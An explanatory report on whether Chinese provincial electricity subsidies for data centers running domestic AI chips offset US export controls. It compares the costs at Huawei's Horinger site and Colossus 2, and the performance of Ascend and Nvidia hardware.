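# Can Targeted Energy Subsidies Neutralize Export Controls on AI Chips?

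## What do the chip controls restrict, and what do the power subsidies pay for?

Export controls require companies to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make such chips. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, have responded by designing their own AI chips, and the Chinese state supports the data centers that buy them, partly through cheap electricity. On November 4, 2025, the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting the power bills of some of China's largest data centers by up to half if the centers used Chinese chips.

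Most Chinese AI chips use more electricity for the same work than those of Nvidia, the American company that leads the market. A government with spare power can therefore compensate for this weakness by subsidizing electricity. How far the subsidy can offset the controls depends on what the controls restrict and which costs the subsidy covers.

### Chips, memory and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a huge store of numbers. Training the model adjusts those numbers using vast amounts of text, and running it uses the finished numbers to answer a question. Both are mostly multiplication and addition in bulk. Most AI chips descend from graphics chips for video games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)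 recounts that researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia's chips in 2012 to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognize what is in a photo. It reports that Nvidia turned its investment toward AI after AlexNet's success.

Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second. A petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a thousand trillion FLOPS. A FLOPS figure means little without the number of bits used to represent each number, because chips compute faster with fewer bits. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip reaches about one petaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers (FP16) and about two with 8-bit numbers (FP8). Analysts add up mixed collections of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak computing power of one H100.

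A chip can reach its peak speed only if memory supplies data fast enough. A chatbot writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read through the model's numbers again. The speed of reading and writing memory (memory bandwidth) therefore often limits how fast a trained model runs. For this reason, AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory and about 40 percent more bandwidth, and it runs large models noticeably faster.

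A data center houses thousands of these chips, the cables that let them work together on one model, and the cooling and power supply. Its IT power is the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and losses. Multiplying IT power by the chips' performance per watt (the computing work done for each unit of electrical power) gives the site's computing power. If the chips do half as much per watt, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power delivers half the computing. To make up the difference, the operator needs another 100 megawatts and must buy more chips to use it. The operator pays for the electricity continuously, as a running cost, and for the chips once, as a capital cost.

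Chinese chips lag in performance per watt partly because of the controls themselves. Chip manufacturing advances in generations called process nodes, which are named in nanometers. Each smaller node packs transistors more densely and generally lets them switch on less energy. The most advanced nodes rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print chip patterns with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never licensed their sale to China, so Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, a commentary from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that all Chinese AI chip companies depend on the capacity of one manufacturer, SMIC. Nvidia's H200 is made by TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, which has EUV machines.

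### The controls from 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that grants export licenses, released the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) reviews these controls, which covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. For AI chips, BIS combined a limit on arithmetic speed with a limit on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower links that stayed within the limits.

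A year later, the bureau began judging chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number. Under the new rule, which took effect on November 17, 2023, the main threshold was 4,800. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and slowing the links between chips no longer avoided the restrictions. The bureau also required companies to notify it before exporting certain chips just below the threshold, and exempted chips for consumer products, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia responded with another redesigned chip, the H20, which had only about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth. This made it weak for training but quite good for running finished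 models.

In December 2024 the bureau extended the licensing requirement to HBM, with a threshold low enough to cover every type then in production, and widened its controls on chipmaking equipment. Earlier that year it had put certain tools for advanced chips under worldwide control, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg covered in *New export controls on advanced technologies*. The HBM rule directly affects Chinese chipmakers, because processors made in China still need this memory. According to MERICS, Chinese memory makers are exploring the use of large quantities of DDR5, a cheaper and slower type that they can produce at home, as a replacement.

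### Reversals in 2025 and the position in December 2026

In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controlled the weights of certain advanced AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the framework. In April it had told Nvidia that selling the H20 chip to China required a license, which stopped the sales. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the chip in China.

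The larger concession followed President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in October 2025. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 had been under a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would normally refuse a license. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved it to case-by-case review, together with AMD's MI325X, similar chips and weaker ones such as the H20. Case-by-case review applies to chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits set just above the MI325X. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips far exceed both limits and remain under the presumption of denial.

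The easier review comes with conditions. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The bureau has since approved licenses for more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million AI chips requested for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), dated November 19, 2026. Some approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Deliveries have lagged far behind approvals. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter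 that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who gave no reason for the halt and did not call it permanent.

While Washington loosened the rules on chip shipments, it tightened the rules on remote access. A Chinese company can use a chip that never enters China by renting time on it over the internet, for example in a data center in Malaysia. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that exporters had needed a license since November 2023 to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. That requirement did not cover data centers under other ownership, but a rule in force since November 19, 2026 does. According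 to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around the existing restrictions by remote computing in third countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, sets out the mechanics:

- An exporter needs a license, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. By the H100's rating that is about 760 chips, a small cluster by current standards. Data centers that operate as one network count together.
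- Data centers that already provided such computing have 90 days to obtain a license, which runs out in mid-February 2027.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license as well, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned customers.
- Most of the unenforced worldwide framework of January 2025 is formally gone.

The rule is in force, but the bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could still amend it. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

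Enforcement of the older rules is also under scrutiny. After 11 hours of questioning, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, though he says the company did not know (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, Fortune). Congress may now go further than the administration. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defense act, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. That would put into statute what is now a licensing policy that the administration can change by itself. Another,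 the Chip Security Act, would make exporters equip chips with some means of showing whether anyone has diverted them. The options include location checks and periodic on-site audits, according to the committee text examined in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. As of December 5, none of these bills was law.

### The electricity subsidy

According to the Financial Times report, the governments of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, three provinces with many data centers, offered large data centers subsidies worth up to 50 percent of their electricity bills. Data centers that run on chips from Nvidia or other foreign suppliers do not qualify, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips*. The provinces acted after technology companies complained to regulators about the cost of running chips from Huawei and from Cambricon,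 a smaller Chinese designer. ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent are among the beneficiaries. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, local governments were also competing for big data center projects by offering cash.

If a Chinese chip draws twice as much power for the same work, a subsidy that halves the electricity bill leaves the operator paying the same for power as it would with the better chip at the full electricity price. The operator still pays more if the ratio is above two, and pays less if it is below. The subsidy does not directly change the price or supply of the chips.

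Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025), by a research firm that follows Chinese policy, interprets the subsidies as Beijing using one of its few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure. Its example is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, and so uses more power than the comparable Nvidia system. Trivium argues that because the state pays much of the electricity bill, Huawei avoids an engineering problem that Nvidia has to solve.

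Il Sole 24 Ore, The Standard and Trivium China all draw on the same Financial Times article, so they count as one source. MERICS also mentions energy subsidies for domestic chips but gives no terms. The 50 percent figure is a maximum, and the terms are those in place in November 2025. The provinces seem likely to have offered such discounts, but it is much less clear what the average data center received.

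The accounts also disagree on why the bills had gone up. The Standard attributes the switch to domestic chips to the American restrictions, while Il Sole 24 Ore blames Beijing's own ban on Nvidia's AI chips. Both causes are real, but they acted at different times. Since 2022, American controls had kept Chinese companies from legally buying Nvidia's most efficient chips, and the companies had used weaker versions made for China. By the autumn of 2025, Washington was again allowing sales of one of these, the H20, but Beijing was discouraging them. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the chip. According to MERICS, the government had begun systematically telling companies to "use domestic" and wanted Chinese suppliers to meet the demand for the H20.

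That pressure continued after the H200 became available. About 600,000 of these chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Several big internet companies had received around 10,000 each, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The provincial subsidies therefore partly cover a cost that Beijing chose to impose on its own companies, and that part does not offset any American control. It pays Chinese companies to be early customers of Chinese chipmakers. Without the condition on domestic chips, the same money would also have made Nvidia's chips cheaper to run.

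Besides subsidizing electricity, China supports AI computing in ways that do not depend on electricity prices. Several cities, including Shanghai, issue compute vouchers that cover part of what young companies pay to rent computing. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a much larger central government plan to spend $295 billion on a national network of data centers running mostly on domestic chips. A program of that size would guarantee chipmakers years of orders.

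### What it would mean to neutralize the controls

To neutralize the controls is to cancel their effect, and the word can carry three different meanings.

The controls are neutralized in terms of **cost** when a Chinese company pays no more for a given amount of computing on domestic chips than it would have paid on the hardware the United States withholds. The comparison has to include chips and buildings as well as power. Subsidies reduce the company's costs in this comparison, although someone in China still pays for them.

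The **quantity** test is whether China has as much computing power, measured in H100e, as it would have had without the controls. If Chinese factories can make only so many chips, a discount on running the chips changes who gets them but not how many there are, at least until the extra demand has paid for new factories.

In the **capability** sense, neutralizing the controls means that Chinese AI models are as good as they would have been if Chinese companies had unrestricted access to chips. This sense is the hardest to measure and the one that American officials care about most. It depends only loosely on the other two, because a laboratory with less computing power can catch up through better methods, and one with equal computing power on paper can fall behind if its chips work badly together.

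An electricity subsidy directly lowers only the cost of running chips. It can also increase the supply of chips by making domestic ones attractive enough that manufacturers expand production. Any effect on capability would come mostly through that larger supply.

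## How much of the hardware gap can cheap electricity pay for?

What a discount on electricity is worth depends on how large the power bill is beside the other costs of a data center. A simple formula gives the yearly total:

> Yearly cost = (capital cost ÷ years of use) + (IT power × overhead × hours × electricity price)

The capital cost covers the chips, the servers and cables around them, the building, and its electrical and cooling equipment. Dividing it by the years of use spreads it evenly over the chips' useful life. The other terms make up the power bill. The overhead multiplies IT power to allow for cooling, lighting and electrical losses, so at 1.2 the site draws 20 percent more power than its computers. Multiplying by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the energy used, and multiplying that by the price per kilowatt-hour (kWh) gives the annual bill.

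### Sizing Horinger from satellite images

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good place to apply the formula because it is one of the largest AI data centers in China, runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and is in one of the three provinces that reportedly offered the power discounts. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI estimated the data center's size, mostly from satellite images.

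Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually sits on the roof or beside the building, so an analyst can use it to estimate how much power the machines inside can draw. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and measures their size, according to its *Methodology*. It then uses these features to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Multiplying that figure by the number of units and dividing by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies gives the IT power.

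Epoch's cooling model seems to work reasonably well. For a Google data center in Omaha, it estimated that seven towers with two fans each provide 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. In other cases, its estimates ranged from 77 to 118 percent of a reference value. Epoch tuned the model partly on this reference data, so errors may be larger at new sites. It expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

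Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye doubt it holds powerful AI chips. In the other two, they found four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power. Three of the four showed signs of activity, such as water vapor above a cooling tower and the colored traces that spinning fans leave in an image.

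To account for empty racks, Epoch AI then applies an occupancy rate of about 76 percent, reported for the whole Horinger development area. This lowers its estimate to 216 MW for all four buildings and 170 MW for the three already operating. Epoch AI expects the fourth to start operating around December 22 (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026, updated November 6).

To convert the site's power into computing capacity, Epoch works out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. It estimates that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the site has an estimated 81,000 H100e. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, presumably because the errors at each step compound.

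The $6.4 billion capital cost is less reliable because Epoch does not know what Huawei paid. Epoch applies the same rate to every data center in its database, $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for computers and networks and $12 billion is for the building, land and power connection. That rate reflects American prices and Nvidia hardware, so the Horinger figure needs checking against Chinese prices.

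### Horinger's yearly bill

Spread over five years of use, $6.4 billion comes to $1.28 billion a year. With a 20 percent overhead, the site draws 204 MW, or about 1.79 billion kWh a year. At 6 US cents per kWh, the power costs about $107 million a year, bringing the yearly total to about $1.39 billion. Halving the power bill would save $54 million a year, about 4 percent of the total.

| Electricity price per kWh | Yearly power bill | Total cost saved by halving the bill | Total cost saved by free power |
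|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | $71 million | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 6 cents | $107 million | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 10 cents | $179 million | 6.1% | 12.3% |

An electricity subsidy can at most make power free, unless it pays companies to use it. Even if power cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, making it free would cut Horinger's computing costs by only an eighth.

Errors in the size of the site hardly affect these percentages, because Epoch's capital cost and the power bill are both proportional to IT power. The assumed lifetime matters more. Halving the bill saves 2.4 percent if the hardware lasts three years and 5.2 percent if it lasts seven.

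The formula also understates the cost of capital by leaving out interest, and overstates it by writing off the buildings over five years although they last much longer. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*, a model of an American site, corrects for both by charging 24 percent of the cost of servers and 13 percent of the cost of buildings each year. At those rates, Horinger's capital would cost about $1.33 billion a year instead of $1.28 billion, so the two simplifications nearly cancel out.

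A third simplification favors the subsidy by treating Horinger's computers as if they drew full power in every hour of the year, which they surely do not. Epoch's American model uses an average of 71 percent of capacity, and Caixin Global's *Expert Calls for Electricity-Computing Integration to Build China's AI Edge* (2026) puts the utilization of AI chips in China below 30 percent. Idle chips still use some power, so the electricity bill does not shrink in proportion, but every idle hour reduces the value of the discount without reducing the capital cost.

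Epoch's flat rate may be too high for a Chinese site. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, an essay from a newsletter on Chinese technology, prices Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the 910C chips, at about $8 million, or some $20,800 per chip. It gives construction costs of about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. At these prices Horinger would have cost about $3.6 billion, a little over half of Epoch's figure. Electricity would then make up 13 percent of the yearly cost, and halving the bill would save 6.5 percent, which is more than 4 percent but still small.

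Other estimates of electricity's share are similar. Epoch's American model puts the total cost of one gigawatt at $8.5 billion a year, and its inputs imply about $590 million for electricity, or 7 percent. ChinaTalk compares 400 MW sites in the two countries over three years. Electricity costs about $350 million in China and just under $600 million in the United States, or 5 and 6 percent of the totals respectively, and ChinaTalk counts it among costs that are "essentially rounding errors". The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, estimates that power for a gigawatt site costs $1.3 billion a year at 15 cents per kWh, well above what large Chinese sites pay, and still calls operating costs modest relative to capital. In *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), Ostrovsky says that operators willing to pay for chips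 can probably pay for power too.

### Power prices in China and the United States

Electricity prices across China range from 0.3 to 0.7 yuan per kWh, or roughly 4 to 10 US cents. The operator of another computing center at Horinger told Li and Yuan (2025), in *Inner Mongolia leads way in green computing, data storage*, that it paid 0.32 yuan, or 4.4 cents. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that has attracted 84 data center projects, the price is 0.3 to 0.35 yuan, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026).

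China's national average sits near the top of that range. Intratec's *Track Electricity Prices* (2026) puts the price for Chinese industry at 0.617 yuan, or about 9 cents, in April 2026. American industry also paid about 9 cents in February 2026, according to government data in EUCI's *Electric prices jump 9% year over year*. The International Energy Agency's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* reports that energy-intensive companies in the European Union paid about twice the American price in 2025 and over 50 percent more than the Chinese price, which suggests that such companies paid somewhat more in China than in the United States. China's price advantage is therefore limited to its inland provinces.

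Local claims about the savings may be too high. According to Caixin Global, cheap power in Ulanqab can save a one-gigawatt data center 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) a year on consumption of 8.8 billion kWh. That is 0.57 yuan per kWh, so the alternative would have to cost around 0.9 yuan per kWh, which is above the national range. Compared with the average industrial price, the saving is closer to 2.5 billion yuan a year.

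The subsidized price is also puzzling. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*, which relies on a Financial Times report, says the discounts should bring power down to about 0.4 yuan, or 5.6 cents. But half a year earlier, the Horinger operator had reported paying less than that. The 0.4 yuan may apply to another province, or the discount may start from a list price that large customers do not pay. Either way, 6 cents is more likely too high than too low as Horinger's price before the discount, so the 4 percent saving is a generous estimate.

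The amounts look smaller still when divided among a model's users. Hu Rong, who heads a power grid research company, told Caixin Global that generating a million tokens, the word fragments a language model writes in, takes 0.1 to 0.3 kWh. At 6 cents per kWh, that electricity costs less than two cents.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

The same formula can be applied to the hardware that Washington withholds, using Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX's AI business owns the site, which runs on Nvidia's Blackwell B200 and B300 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 1,112,000 H100e on 946 MW of IT power, with a capital cost of $35.8 billion. That is about 14 times Horinger's computing on less than six times the power. Colossus 2 is the world's largest AI data center by computing power but no longer by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*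 (2026) ranks a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle first, at 1,037 MW.

Dividing power by computing gives 2.1 kW per H100e at Horinger and 0.85 kW at Colossus 2. Equipment specifications give similar figures without relying on satellite images. A CloudMatrix 384 draws about 600 kW, or 2.1 kW per H100e, and Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 145 kW, or 0.8 kW per H100e. Huawei's hardware therefore needs about two and a half times the power for the same peak computing. The difference comes mostly from the chips, since SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts a 910C at a third of a Blackwell chip's performance.

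| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| IT power per H100e | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |
| Assumed electricity price per kWh | 6 cents | 9 cents |
| Yearly electricity cost per H100e | $1,320 | $800 |
| Yearly total per H100e, Epoch's flat capital rate | $17,100 | $7,200 |
| Yearly total per H100e, ChinaTalk's hardware and construction prices | $10,200 | $5,700 |

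The subsidy more than closes the gap in electricity costs. Without it, Horinger pays about 65 percent more for power per H100e than Colossus 2 does, even though its price per kWh is a third lower. *AI's Bottleneck Is Power*, by ruima, finds a smaller gap of around 40 percent from a simplified comparison of the same two kinds of hardware. With the bill halved, Horinger pays $660 per H100e, less than Colossus 2.

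The last two rows of the table give different estimates of the gap in total cost. The second-to-last row uses Epoch's flat capital rate per megawatt, which exaggerates the gap because it automatically assigns higher capital costs to less efficient chips. The last row uses actual equipment prices from ChinaTalk, though it prices all of Colossus 2's racks like the slightly older B200 version. Halving the electricity bill closes about 7 percent of the gap at Epoch's rate and about 15 percent at ChinaTalk's prices. Free power would close 13 or 30 percent, respectively.

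Inefficient chips also raise the cost of the building, which an electricity discount does not reduce. Horinger needs about 2.5 kW of total site capacity per H100e, including cooling, compared with 1 kW at Colossus 2. At ChinaTalk's construction prices, the building costs about $15,000 per H100e at Horinger and $10,000 at Colossus 2. Cheaper construction in China makes up for only part of the difference in efficiency.

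Horinger is also unlikely to catch up on efficiency soon. Epoch expects another building there in early 2028, with about 76,000 chips of the newer Ascend 950 generation. It would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 3.6 kW per H100e. One likely reason is a change in who makes Huawei's chips. Many of the processors in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's chip roadmap, while the 950 depends much more on China's SMIC. As Huawei switches to chips that China can make for itself, each unit of computing may need more power, and the electricity discount would have to grow to offset that.

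### Running models and training them

Memory bandwidth often matters more than peak computing power for running a trained model, and Huawei's chips compare much better on bandwidth.

Epoch AI compares the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, with Nvidia's B300. With 4-bit numbers (FP4), the 950DT reaches 2,000 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) and the B300 reaches 13,500. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and about $40,000 for the B300, so the Huawei chip delivers 0.10 TFLOPS per dollar and the Nvidia chip 0.34. The two tie on memory bandwidth at 0.2 gigabytes per second per dollar, since the B300 has twice the bandwidth at twice the price.

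The 950DT has no authoritative price, and Epoch offers $20,000 only as a reasonable guess. Everything that follows depends on it.

The table adds five years of electricity to the price of each chip to show where a discount can matter. Epoch's figures imply about 1.8 kW of IT power per 950DT in the coming Horinger building and about 2.15 kW per Blackwell chip in Colossus 2. The table also includes the H200, which Washington now licenses for export to China. ChinaTalk's figures imply that each H200 costs about $26,900, before the American government's 25 percent cut, and uses about 1.3 kW. The table uses 6 cents per kWh and a 20 percent overhead throughout, and applies the discount only to the Huawei chip.

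| Chip | Price plus five years of power | Per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth | Per PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, full power price | $25,600 | $6,400 | $25,600 |
| Ascend 950DT, half power price | $22,800 | $5,700 | $22,800 |
| Ascend 950DT, free power | $20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | $31,000 | $6,500 | $15,700 |
| Nvidia B300 | $46,800 | $5,800 | $9,500 |

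For memory-limited work, halving the electricity bill takes the 950DT from roughly the same cost as the H200 to about 12 percent cheaper, and from 9 percent more expensive than the B300 to slightly cheaper. When the alternatives are this close, a subsidy worth a few percent of total cost can decide a purchase. However, the 950DT needs more site capacity for the same bandwidth, and the extra construction would erase its cost advantage over the B300 and reduce its advantage over the H200. At a price of $25,000, the 950DT would be more expensive than both Nvidia chips for this work, even with the discount.

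Only part of the work of running a model depends on memory speed. When a chatbot reads a user's question, a stage called prefill, the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. When the chatbot writes its answer, a stage called decode, memory bandwidth limits the speed. Huawei's 950 line has a separate chip for each stage. The 950PR handles prefill with cheaper, slower memory, and the 950DT handles decode with scarce high-bandwidth memory. The near-tie in the table therefore applies best to decode.

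Training depends much more on arithmetic, and here the discount cannot make the 950DT the cheaper chip. Epoch's *Methodology* notes that most large training runs use 8-bit numbers, for which the B300's advantage is smaller than with 4-bit ones. But even with free electricity, a PFLOPS of 8-bit computing costs more on the 950DT than on an H200 at the full electricity price, and about twice as much as on a B300.

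Software widens the gap further. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's more mature software to keep its chips busier than Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. When they can't, they can train on domestic chips at a higher cost.

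This may be too pessimistic about training, because training also has to wait for memory some of the time. ChinaTalk assumes that a chip performs 200 operations for every byte it fetches during large training runs, and on that assumption memory limits all the systems it compares. By its figures, a Chinese data center full of CloudMatrix systems costs about $54,000 per usable PFLOPS over three years, against $42,000 for an American one with Blackwell chips. This gap of about 30 percent is far smaller than the ratios in the table, but free electricity would still close only about a fifth of it.

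### Paying for the chips instead

The direct way to make domestic computing as cheap as the computing that Washington withholds is to lower the price of the chip. The 950DT's price would have to fall from $20,000 to about $5,900 to match the B300's arithmetic per dollar at FP4, or to about $8,100 to match it at 8-bit precision.

Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If all of them needed the same cut of about $14,100, the subsidy would cost roughly $21 billion a year, or $18 billion on the 8-bit measure. This is a rough indication of scale, not a forecast, because only about 320,000 of the chips are 950DTs, and the others have different speeds and presumably different prices. For the 950DTs alone, the subsidy would cost about $4.5 billion.

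Halving the power bill would save the owner of a 950DT about $2,800 over five years, a fifth of the price cut that the chip needs. Free power would save $5,600. Half-price electricity for 1.5 million such chips would cost the state about $4.2 billion over the chips' lifetime.

China's government could afford $21 billion a year, which is about 7 percent of the $295 billion that Beijing reportedly plans to spend on a national network of data centers. It can also subsidize chips by means other than cheap electricity. Shanghai's compute vouchers, for example, lower the rent on computing, which includes the price of the chips. China can therefore probably offset most of the controls' effect on the cost of computing, provided that most of the money goes to chips.

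The calculation assumes that the subsidy reaches the buyer. If buyers are already competing for every chip that Huawei can make, giving them more money will mostly raise the price. On the other hand, the $20,000 is a guess at a price, and Huawei's production cost may be a good deal lower. In that case, the state could spend less than $21 billion by pressing the company to give up some of its margin.

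## Can many weaker chips and more power do the work of fewer, better ones?

Comparing chips by price treats each one as if it worked alone, but a large model does not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in April 2026, consists of 1.6 trillion numbers. At 8 bits each they take up 1,600 gigabytes, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory. Engineers split such a model across many chips, which then have to exchange intermediate results for every token that the model reads or writes. The output of the whole group is a product:

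> Useful computing = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak that the chips actually reach

American controls limit the peak speed of each chip. Huawei responds by using more chips, and it connects them with very fast links because a chip computes nothing while it waits for data. Each added chip and link increases the power bill.

### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's 72-chip rack

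Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Huawei built its main system of this kind in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Most of them work for Huawei, and the rest work for SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers. Each server has eight 910C chips, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips, which route data. Four servers fill a rack, and 12 racks hold all 384 AI chips. Another four racks contain only switches.

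Each of a server's seven switch chips has one link to each of 16 switch chips in the central racks. Each central switch chip has 48 ports, one for every server, so the system has 48 servers of eight AI chips, or 384 in total. The network is non-blocking, meaning that all the AI chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Data moves less than 3 percent slower between servers than within one.

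Copper cables carry such fast signals only a few meters, so the links between racks use light. SemiAnalysis counts 6,912 optical transceivers (devices that convert electrical signals to light and back) in Huawei's system, or 18 for every AI chip. It describes the system as entirely optical, while Epoch AI reports that copper connects the chips within a rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 needs no optics for its fastest links because it fits 72 Blackwell chips into one rack. Nvidia announced a 256-chip optical system in 2022 but never put it into production because, according to SemiAnalysis, it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei has accepted those drawbacks because it cannot get better chips.

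SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in April 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces its figures:

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Computing power with 16-bit numbers | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 |
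| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per TFLOPS | 0.81 W | 1.87 W | 2.3 |

The SemiAnalysis article now gives slightly worse ratios for Huawei, whose system uses 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's and 2.5 times the power per FLOPS. These ratios are consistent with the 600 kW used in the Horinger comparison. At 600 kW, each 910C draws 1.6 kW, including its share of the network's power. That is about three quarters as much as a Blackwell chip, but the 910C delivers less than a third of the FLOPS.

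CloudMatrix as a whole beats the Nvidia rack on every measure of performance, but it is a much larger machine. A fairer comparison is between one rack and the share of CloudMatrix an operator needs to replace it. The table below uses the 600 kW figure and the Horinger calculation's assumptions of 6 cents per kWh and a 20 percent overhead.

| To match one NVL72 rack in | 910C chips needed | Power | Extra electricity cost per year |
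|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 231 | 360 kW | $136,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 180 | 280 kW | $86,000 |
| Memory capacity | 108 | 170 kW | $15,000 |

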